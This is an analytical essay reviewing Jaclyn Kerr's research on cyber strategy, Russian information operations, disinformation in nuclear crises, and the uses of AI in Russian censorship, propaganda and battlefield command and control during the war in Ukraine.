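Kerr describes two ways a state tends to react to this kind of surprise. In "domain concept stretching," it widens its own idea of the domain to include whatever has just hurt it. In "strategic emulation," it copies parts of the rival's approach.

Her main example is the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, which listed Russia's attempts to influence public opinion and elections among the problems it was meant to address. On the day of the November 2018 midterms, Cyber Command disrupted the Internet Research Agency. A few years earlier, the Pentagon would not have counted that company's posts as part of the cyberspace domain.

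This is a clear case of stretching but a weaker one of emulation, since disrupting a propaganda operation is different from running one. Kerr mostly warns about what could come next. If democracies spread disinformation too, they would make the practice look normal, and Russia's reputation would suffer less for it. They would probably also be worse at it, because their laws and values restrict them. Even a defensive campaign could give the military too large a role in public debate.

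Kerr's coauthor Lin lists American information operations against adversaries, in response to theirs, as one of three areas to consider in his own article. He also calls the shortage of remedies the weakest part of his joint paper with Kerr. Remedies are difficult partly because a successful campaign is hard to detect, since it persuades people that they already want what the adversary wants. Any official finding that such a campaign is underway will also be politically contentious.

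Later documents do not suggest that influence operations have come to dominate American cyber policy. SIPRI (2024), a Swedish peace research institute, found that US government reports still strongly emphasized managing risks to critical infrastructure. The White House issued a new cyber strategy in March 2026. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Cyber Threats and the New Cyber Strategy for America* (2026) records a symposium where experts compared it with the 2018 and 2023 strategies. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Experts Weigh in on the 2026 Cyber Strategy*, Megan Stifel writes that the new strategy's six pillars closely resemble earlier priorities, and that the administration moved away from a draft that put offense first.

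Kerr would prefer that governments consider alternatives before they copy a rival, such as making themselves harder to hurt or responding with methods that suit them better. She wants the diplomats who negotiate rules for cyberspace and the officers who write military strategy to plan together and consult people who study other countries' domestic politics. She also asks democracies to remember the benefits of a global internet, which are easy to forget after an attack.

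Kerr's most distinctive proposal is to treat human rights abuses as an early warning. When a government accepts damage to its reputation to jail bloggers or shut down a network, it shows what it believes could bring it down. It may then see foreign support for those bloggers as aggression and build weapons to respond in kind. If American planners had read Russian repression after 2011 this way, they would have had reason to ask how Russia might use information against them.

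The signal would also produce many false alarms, because dozens of governments censor the web or arrest critics but few of them interfere in a distant country's elections. Planners can study a government's abuses to learn what it fears, but they would need other evidence to judge whether it has the means and will to act on that fear abroad.

Each of these choices has drawbacks. For example, tighter rules for platforms can suppress legitimate speech, and national regulation can break up the global internet. Kerr's chapter "Long-Term Tradeoffs in Cybersecurity Policy Decisions" appears in *Achieving Cyber Risk Resilience*, a special report from the National Bureau of Asian Research. The report is meant to help countries weigh competing values and decide where to spend limited resources.

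### Could opportunism explain 2016?

One of Kerr's two claims about 2016 is that a narrow idea of cyberspace left the United States unprepared for Russia's attack, and the evidence for it is good. The Defense Science Board overlooked this kind of attack in 2015, and the Pentagon changed its strategy afterward. The claim does not depend on Russia's motive.

The other claim, that Russia acted largely out of fear, is harder to establish. Russia may have interfered without feeling threatened, simply because doing so was cheap, easy to deny and likely to hurt a stronger rival. Lin and Kerr (2017) had already helped to explain why that would be attractive in *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations*. No country can match the United States in conventional military power, they write, so its adversaries look for other ways to confront it. Information operations suit them because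 publishing online is inexpensive and often anonymous, and because free societies are especially vulnerable and have "no good solutions" for countering such campaigns on a large scale.

Wilde and Sherman are closer to Kerr on Russia's motive, but they call its information war "less an escalation than a projection" of the regime's concern for its own survival. They quote the diplomat George Kennan, who wrote in 1947 that Soviet leaders needed a foreign menace to justify dictatorship. Kennan also seemed to think those leaders believed in the menace. If Putin's government likewise believes in a foreign menace and uses it to justify its rule, American restraint might not have calmed it much.

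Soviet history complicates Kerr's account of where Russia's methods for manipulating foreigners came from. The KGB had a department for spreading disinformation abroad long before the internet. In the mid-1970s the KGB ran at least 20 operations against the exiled writer Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn in Zurich, partly because its chairman worried about subversion at home. That supports the link Kerr draws between domestic fear and foreign operations. But Russia had the idea of manipulating foreigners before it experimented with controlling its own internet, though those experiments probably improved its technique.

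American and Russian interests also conflicted. Washington may not have been planning a revolution in Russia, but Clinton promised to help people evade censorship that authoritarian governments considered necessary to their security. If the United States had understood Russian fears better, it might have avoided a surprise without settling that dispute.

Kerr expects more such surprises because digital technology now reaches into so many parts of life and governments fear different things. She suggests that new friction could arise over connected devices, cryptocurrency markets or AI. This is plausible, but she bases the prediction mainly on one case and examines no other in similar depth.

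Almost all of Kerr's evidence also concerns Russia. She describes China as a censor and a cosponsor of the UN proposals, but does not trace how its leaders' fears led to any particular operation abroad. China shared Russia's broad idea of information security, yet she describes no Chinese equivalent of Russia's 2016 operation. A different idea of cyberspace may make such an attack easier to imagine, but something else must explain why one government carries it out and another does not.

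"Escalation" in this argument also falls well short of war. In their introduction to the book, Chesney and colleagues report a scholarly consensus that states conduct most cyber operations below the threshold of armed conflict. The 2016 interference fits that pattern because it brought the rivalry into elections and public debate without starting a war.

### False information in a nuclear crisis

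The stakes would be higher if an information campaign coincided with a nuclear crisis. In *Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem*, Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr (2020) ask how the modern flow of news, rumor and intelligence would affect such a crisis. A crisis is stable when neither side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. This depends on what leaders believe about each other, because a leader who expects an attack may strike first, even if the other side never planned to attack.

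The damage starts before a crisis, because officials in a polarized country find it harder to agree on what an adversary wants, and policy toward that adversary may change with each government. Disinformation makes this worse. After Russia's operations in Ukraine in 2014 and in the 2016 US election, Western governments had less reason to believe Russian complaints about security, though some may have been sincere. Leaders can also threaten each other in public without consulting experts, as Donald Trump did in his 2017 tweets at North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

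A false report of a nuclear explosion in disputed territory could then spread online, as the two authors suggest, and the public might hear of it before the president does. In 1962, John F. Kennedy had six days to deliberate before he announced that there were Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the White House persuaded *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* to hold the story. A president today would probably have to answer rumors and demands for action while officials were still checking the report.

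Those officials would have to sort through a lot of secret and public information very quickly. People under that pressure rely more on what they already believe, so analysts who expect aggression are more likely to accept a false report of it. The president could call the other side's leader, but a government that routinely denies its own operations will struggle to make a true denial believable. The public may also be panicking, and backing down may look like weakness. The president could end up ordering a strike in response to something that never happened.

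An adversary could also try to cause such confusion on purpose. During the conflict in Ukraine, information operations targeted people through their cell phones. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr suggest that an adversary could use similar methods on the people who run a country's nuclear forces, to weaken confidence that its weapons would work. A third party could plant false reports to provoke a crisis between two other states.

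Some leaders would be more exposed than others. In 2020 the authors noted that Trump seemed to have little interest in intelligence, while Putin reportedly got almost all his information from it. A rumor on social media might therefore reach an American president directly, but it would affect a Russian one mainly if it got into his intelligence agencies' reports.

Conditions today are better in some ways than they were during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took hours or days to arrive and be translated, and could be out of date by then. The US Navy dropped depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, and the crew of one submarine thought they might be under attack. It carried a nuclear weapon, which was not used because one officer refused. Today satellites would probably reveal a missile deployment sooner, and leaders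 can reach each other almost at once. Some uncertainty is also useful, because a state that was sure a crisis would never turn nuclear would have less reason to avoid starting one.

Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr show how false information could push a leader toward a nuclear strike, but not how likely that is. They rely on reasoning and historical comparison, and call for research on how the new information environment affects decisions about war. More recent crises could provide some of the missing evidence. Freedman and Williams study state-led digital information campaigns in four settings, including the 2019 confrontation between India and Pakistan over Kashmir. Both countries had nuclear weapons and large social media audiences.

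## What AI changes in information control and in war

Kerr concluded her 2018 report on Russian internet control by predicting that better AI software might finally let Russia censor everything, but that the government would more likely use it for finer targeting, stronger emotional manipulation and more convincing propaganda. She expected the government to use the same tools on Russians and foreigners.

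### Why Kerr expected better propaganda

The case for total censorship was that software able to read posts and recognize images might cheaply inspect everything people posted, which Russia had struggled to do. The software could also help the police enforce laws they had applied to only a few people.

The same advances would help propagandists. Sentiment analysis, which estimates the emotion in text, could show which messages angered or frightened a particular group. Micro-targeting, which Kerr illustrates with the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, could then send each group a different message. Deepfakes, or fabricated recordings of real people, were becoming cheaper and more lifelike. In some experiments, people could not tell a chatbot from a human.

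Kerr chose between the two uses by looking at what Russia already did. If its mix of propaganda and selective punishment kept working, the government had little reason to take on the burden of censoring everyone, and AI would improve its existing methods. Russia could also use propaganda techniques abroad, unlike a domestic censorship system.

AI systems learn from large amounts of data, and much of the discussion in 2018 was about how much the Chinese government had. Kerr pointed out that Russia probably had plenty too, from SORM and from recent laws that made companies store users' data. This part of her argument is weak because, besides the problem of encryption, a system that learns to persuade people needs data on how they reacted to earlier messages, which social networks record better than wiretaps do.

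### How the forecast has held up

The forecast depended on limited censorship continuing to work, but the Kremlin stopped relying on limited censorship after 2022. AI did not make the crackdown possible, because deep packet inspection, lists of approved sites and shutdowns can all work without it.

AI has mattered more for censorship that would otherwise require a person to read the text. The news outlet Coda Story reported in 2025 that Roskomnadzor had developed software that scans long texts for references to illegal drugs. Publishers can submit a manuscript before publication and receive either a list of flagged passages or an all-clear. One person in the industry said that neural networks do read the books, but had always assumed that censors and the people who report books to them do not.

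Machine screening strengthens the self-censorship that Kerr described. A publisher who knows that software will scan every page has more reason to cut anything doubtful. The state can also check books that no official would have opened.

The government has also kept seeking more data. The FSB demanded round-the-clock access to Alisa, the smart-home system of the Russian technology company Yandex. Yandex refused and was fined 10,000 rubles (about $120). The demand shows what the FSB wants to collect but gives little evidence of what it can analyze. Since September 2025, workers from nine foreign countries have had to install an app called Amina, which sends their location to the interior ministry. If the app sends nothing for more than three days, the worker is put on a register that bars them from banking, marrying, owning property or enrolling their children in school. This surveillance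 is severe but requires only a phone and a database.

The prediction about propaganda is harder to judge. *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr 2023) describes wartime campaigns that broadly fit it. Russian accounts told Europeans that Ukrainian refugees and aid to Ukraine were making them poorer, and in Poland they played on old ethnic grievances. Google found that most of the covert Russian operations it disrupted on its services aimed to keep up support for the war inside Russia. So Russia tailored its messages and used similar methods at home and abroad. But Kerr does not attribute any of these campaigns to AI, and fake accounts and state media had already spread such propaganda without it.

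To show that AI made the propaganda more convincing, researchers would have to measure its effect on audiences. Kerr notes that since 2016 they have collected much more evidence of Russian activity than of its impact.

### Why Russia's cyberattacks fell short of expectations

Kerr wrote the 2023 paper for CNA, a US defense research organization, mainly to compare Russia's cyberattacks on Ukraine with what experts had predicted.

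Many experts expected Russia to launch severe cyberattacks if it invaded Ukraine. Russian hackers had cut power to parts of the country in 2015 and 2016, and in 2017 their NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to some 65 countries. Many experts thought Russia had held back its worst attacks because it was not yet openly at war. Most early exercises that simulated an invasion began with cyberattacks that disabled Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid. Some experts also expected attacks on Western banks in retaliation for sanctions.

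Russia launched large-scale cyberattacks against Ukraine. On the eve of the invasion, a Russian military intelligence unit used data-destroying malware against 19 Ukrainian government and infrastructure organizations. The next day, an attack on the satellite company Viasat cut internet connections in Ukraine and across Europe and disrupted more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. By late April 2022, Microsoft had counted 237 cyber operations against Ukraine. Ukraine's computer emergency team reported more than 1,123 attacks in the first six months, three times the earlier rate.

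Yet the cyberattacks did not cause a nationwide blackout or a banking collapse. Russian forces seized internet providers' buildings to cut off access and shelled the grid to cut the power. In April 2022 Ukrainian defenders found and disabled malware that could have left two million people without electricity. Conventional bombing, by contrast, shut down more than 40 percent of the power grid.

Analysts have explained this gap in several ways. Russia planned for a short war, while complex cyberattacks can take months or years to prepare. Its FSB, GRU (military intelligence) and SVR (foreign intelligence) compete with one another, and it has no single cyber command. Russia had also never shown that it could repeat its power grid attacks on a national scale.

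Another explanation is Ukraine's defenses, which it had been improving since 2014. American military specialists searched its networks for intruders in the weeks before the invasion, and Western companies moved its data to servers abroad. New AI tools played a small part by helping defenders detect attacks early. Russia may also have held back, either to keep using Ukrainian networks for spying or to save its best weapons for later.

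Some scholars think the cause lies in cyberattacks themselves, because an attacker often cannot be sure when malware will work or how much damage it will do. This uncertainty matters less in spying than in a military operation where troops must advance at a set hour.

### Two camps of analysts

By late 2023, experts still disagreed about how much cyberattacks had mattered in the war in Ukraine. Officials and companies that defended Ukraine's networks described the most active cyberwar ever seen, while many outside scholars wrote that the expected cyberwar never came. Kerr argues that both had a point, because the defenders were counting attacks, many of them secret, while the scholars were looking for effects on the war.

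Kerr warns against assuming that a busy attacker is an effective one, or that a country skilled at covert interference in peacetime will be equally good at cyberattacks in open war. She also warns against concluding from Russia's poor showing in the war in Ukraine that its covert interference is weak too. Ukraine depends on foreign weapons and money, so propaganda that slowly wears down its supporters could still do it serious harm.

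*Cyber Operations during the Russo-Ukrainian War*, a study from the Washington research institute CSIS, supports the sceptical case. Its researchers identified 47 publicly attributed Russian cyber incidents between November 2021 and May 2022. Incidents were 75 percent more frequent than in the years before the war, but less severe on average. Only four had military targets, and none of the 47 won a concession from Ukraine. Similarly, only one of 113 incidents that Russia started against its rivals between 2000 and 2020 led to a concession.

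These figures are good evidence that cyberattacks alone could not defeat Ukraine, but weaker evidence about smaller effects, because the sample ends less than three months into the invasion and leaves out anything that never became public, such as successful spying on the Ukrainian army. The fall in average severity may also be partly due to better reporting, since the many companies watching Ukraine's networks probably recorded minor attacks that they would once have missed. CSIS acknowledges that it cannot tell whether Russia chose milder attacks or Ukraine stopped the worse ones.

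In *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, Sherman (2025) draws on Kerr's list of explanations and argues that several are true at once. He also doubts that counting and scoring operations can show why they failed. His main advice is to separate what Russian hackers can do from how well Russia used them in this war.

There are so many explanations that almost any outcome would fit one of them, but the length of the war allows a partial test. If hasty planning had been the main problem, Russia's attacks should have become much more damaging once it had time to prepare. Three years into the war, Sherman still saw a wide gap between the predictions and the results. That suggests more lasting causes, such as rivalry between the agencies, Ukraine's defenses or the limits of cyberattacks, but it doesn't show which mattered most.

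### Drones, jamming and the loss of engineers

Russia adapted more visibly in its use of drones and electronic warfare (jamming or intercepting an enemy's signals). Kerr covers both in "Russia's asymmetric enablers," a chapter on tools that let a weaker side offset a stronger one. It appears in *Assessing Russian plans for military regeneration* (2024), by Boulègue, Bronk and colleagues for the London institute Chatham House. The chapter also covers cyberattacks, propaganda and anti-satellite weapons, and mentions AI only as a support for the other tools.

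Russia had a strong reputation in electronic warfare, but in the first months Ukraine did surprisingly well at both flying drones and jamming Russian ones. Russia's jammers were large, vehicle-mounted systems that were too slow to keep up with mobile units. Russia also lacked several types of drone, and its artillery took so long to act on drone footage that the targets had often moved. Russian volunteers filled some of the gaps with cheap Chinese drones, and the government bought others from Iran.

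By 2023 Russia had placed hundreds of smaller jammers along the front and was using drones to find targets, direct fire and attack. The advantage has since shifted back and forth as each side countered the other's latest method. Kerr writes that these cycles have made it harder for either army to concentrate large forces and have increased interest in automation. For example, a drone that can steer itself toward a target is less vulnerable to jamming of its link to the operator.

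Russia's ability to keep adapting depends partly on engineers and chips, and the country has been losing both. Technology workers were already emigrating before 2022, and the invasion turned this into a mass exodus. Foreign companies also left, and the United States and the European Union restricted exports of important technology. Russia has tried to keep its programmers with special incentives and to make more components at home. It still depends heavily on China and on smuggling, which have so far spared it the worst effects.

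Kerr advises Western governments to enforce export controls more tightly and make it easier for Russian technology workers to emigrate. She also wants them to expose Russian propaganda campaigns early and publish intelligence that forces the Kremlin to account for its failures. Above all, she tells them to keep supporting Ukraine, because a long war uses up the money and equipment Russia would need to rebuild.

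Kerr advises adding to the Kremlin's troubles with its own public, but she also argues that Russian leaders treat foreign influence on their citizens as an attack. Following her advice could therefore provoke them, a risk she does not discuss in the chapter. The added provocation may be small, because publishing true information is different from spreading disinformation and Russia is already waging a war that the West opposes.

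### AI in the Russian military

Later research supports Kerr's point that Russia can adapt without a strong technology industry. CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, which covers developments into late 2025, finds that Russia has put aside its plan for one automated system linking every sensor, commander and weapon, and has concentrated on smaller programs for particular tasks at the front. Many of these help soldiers use drones, which by one Russian officer's account carry out up to 80 percent of the army's fire missions.

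The best-documented example is Glaz/Groza, a pair of programs for directing artillery. A drone operator puts the crosshairs on a target and marks it with one click. Glaz works out the coordinates and sends them to a tablet running Groza, which calculates how to aim the gun. After the first shell lands, the operator marks the point of impact and Groza corrects the aim. According to CSIS, this has cut the time between spotting a target and hitting it from hours to a few minutes. Most of this is ordinary automation, and the calculations do not require AI.

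Russian specialists rate their software for visual and audio data as tested or ready for use, and some attack drones use it to identify and home in on targets. The specialists rate their software for analyzing text as still experimental. Russian developers make up for some of this weakness by adapting models that others have published, including Mistral from France, Qwen from China and Meta's LLaMA from the United States.

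Kerr's export controls can make it harder for Russia to get the chips that run AI, but they cannot take back a model that anyone can download.

CSIS also describes a less rigid and top-down system than Kerr does. Volunteers and civilian engineers wrote much of the new software, and the army then adopted what worked and taught it in its training schools. Even so, Russian military scholars estimated in early 2025 that their forces were one and a half to two years behind Ukraine in software for managing drones.

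Russia's information controls have sometimes hampered its own military. Drone units had been using Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, to share live video and coordinate attacks. When the authorities banned it in 2024, they disrupted the army's communications, and some soldiers turned to VPNs to get back on. This was another instance of the digital dilemma, but this time it affected troops in combat.

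The Russian military has also learned that raw data is not enough. Russia had already been filming drone attacks for years. In mid-2025 Defense Minister Andrei Belousov ordered a database of the losses that drones had inflicted on Ukraine. It links each video to its pilot and to the result of the strike, which makes the footage much more useful for training AI. The surveillance data in Kerr's 2018 forecast would need similar work, since a large archive helps little until someone organizes and labels it.

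### What this means for strategic stability

So far, AI has changed how Russia fights at the front more than the nuclear balance. Software that aims mortars faster gives governments little reason to strike first. Programs that advise senior commanders could matter more. Russian planners want AI to forecast how a battle will develop, including likely losses and the speed of an advance, while the commander still makes the decision. A wrong forecast presented with high confidence could still push the commander to attack too soon. This danger is limited for now because such programs would depend on text analysis, which Russia has found difficult.

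The war also offers some reassurance about surprise attacks. Russia opened with missiles and cyberattacks meant to paralyze Ukraine, but they failed. If well-prepared defenders can usually survive the first blow, governments have less reason to strike early. Kerr thinks Ukraine's cyber defense may be evidence that defenders can survive such attacks, but she considers it too soon to be sure and expects the balance between attack and defense to keep changing with the technology. She also notes that Russian hackers altered some of their malware to keep it inside Ukrainian networks, presumably to avoid drawing in other countries.

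Space is a greater worry. Russia has repeatedly tried to jam Starlink, the American satellite network that Ukraine relies on for communications, with limited success. In February 2024, reports emerged that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use in orbit. In a chapter in Boulègue and colleagues, Kerr explains that such a weapon could threaten networks of hundreds or thousands of satellites, which are hard to destroy one at a time. The explosion would also damage satellites of countries not involved in the war.
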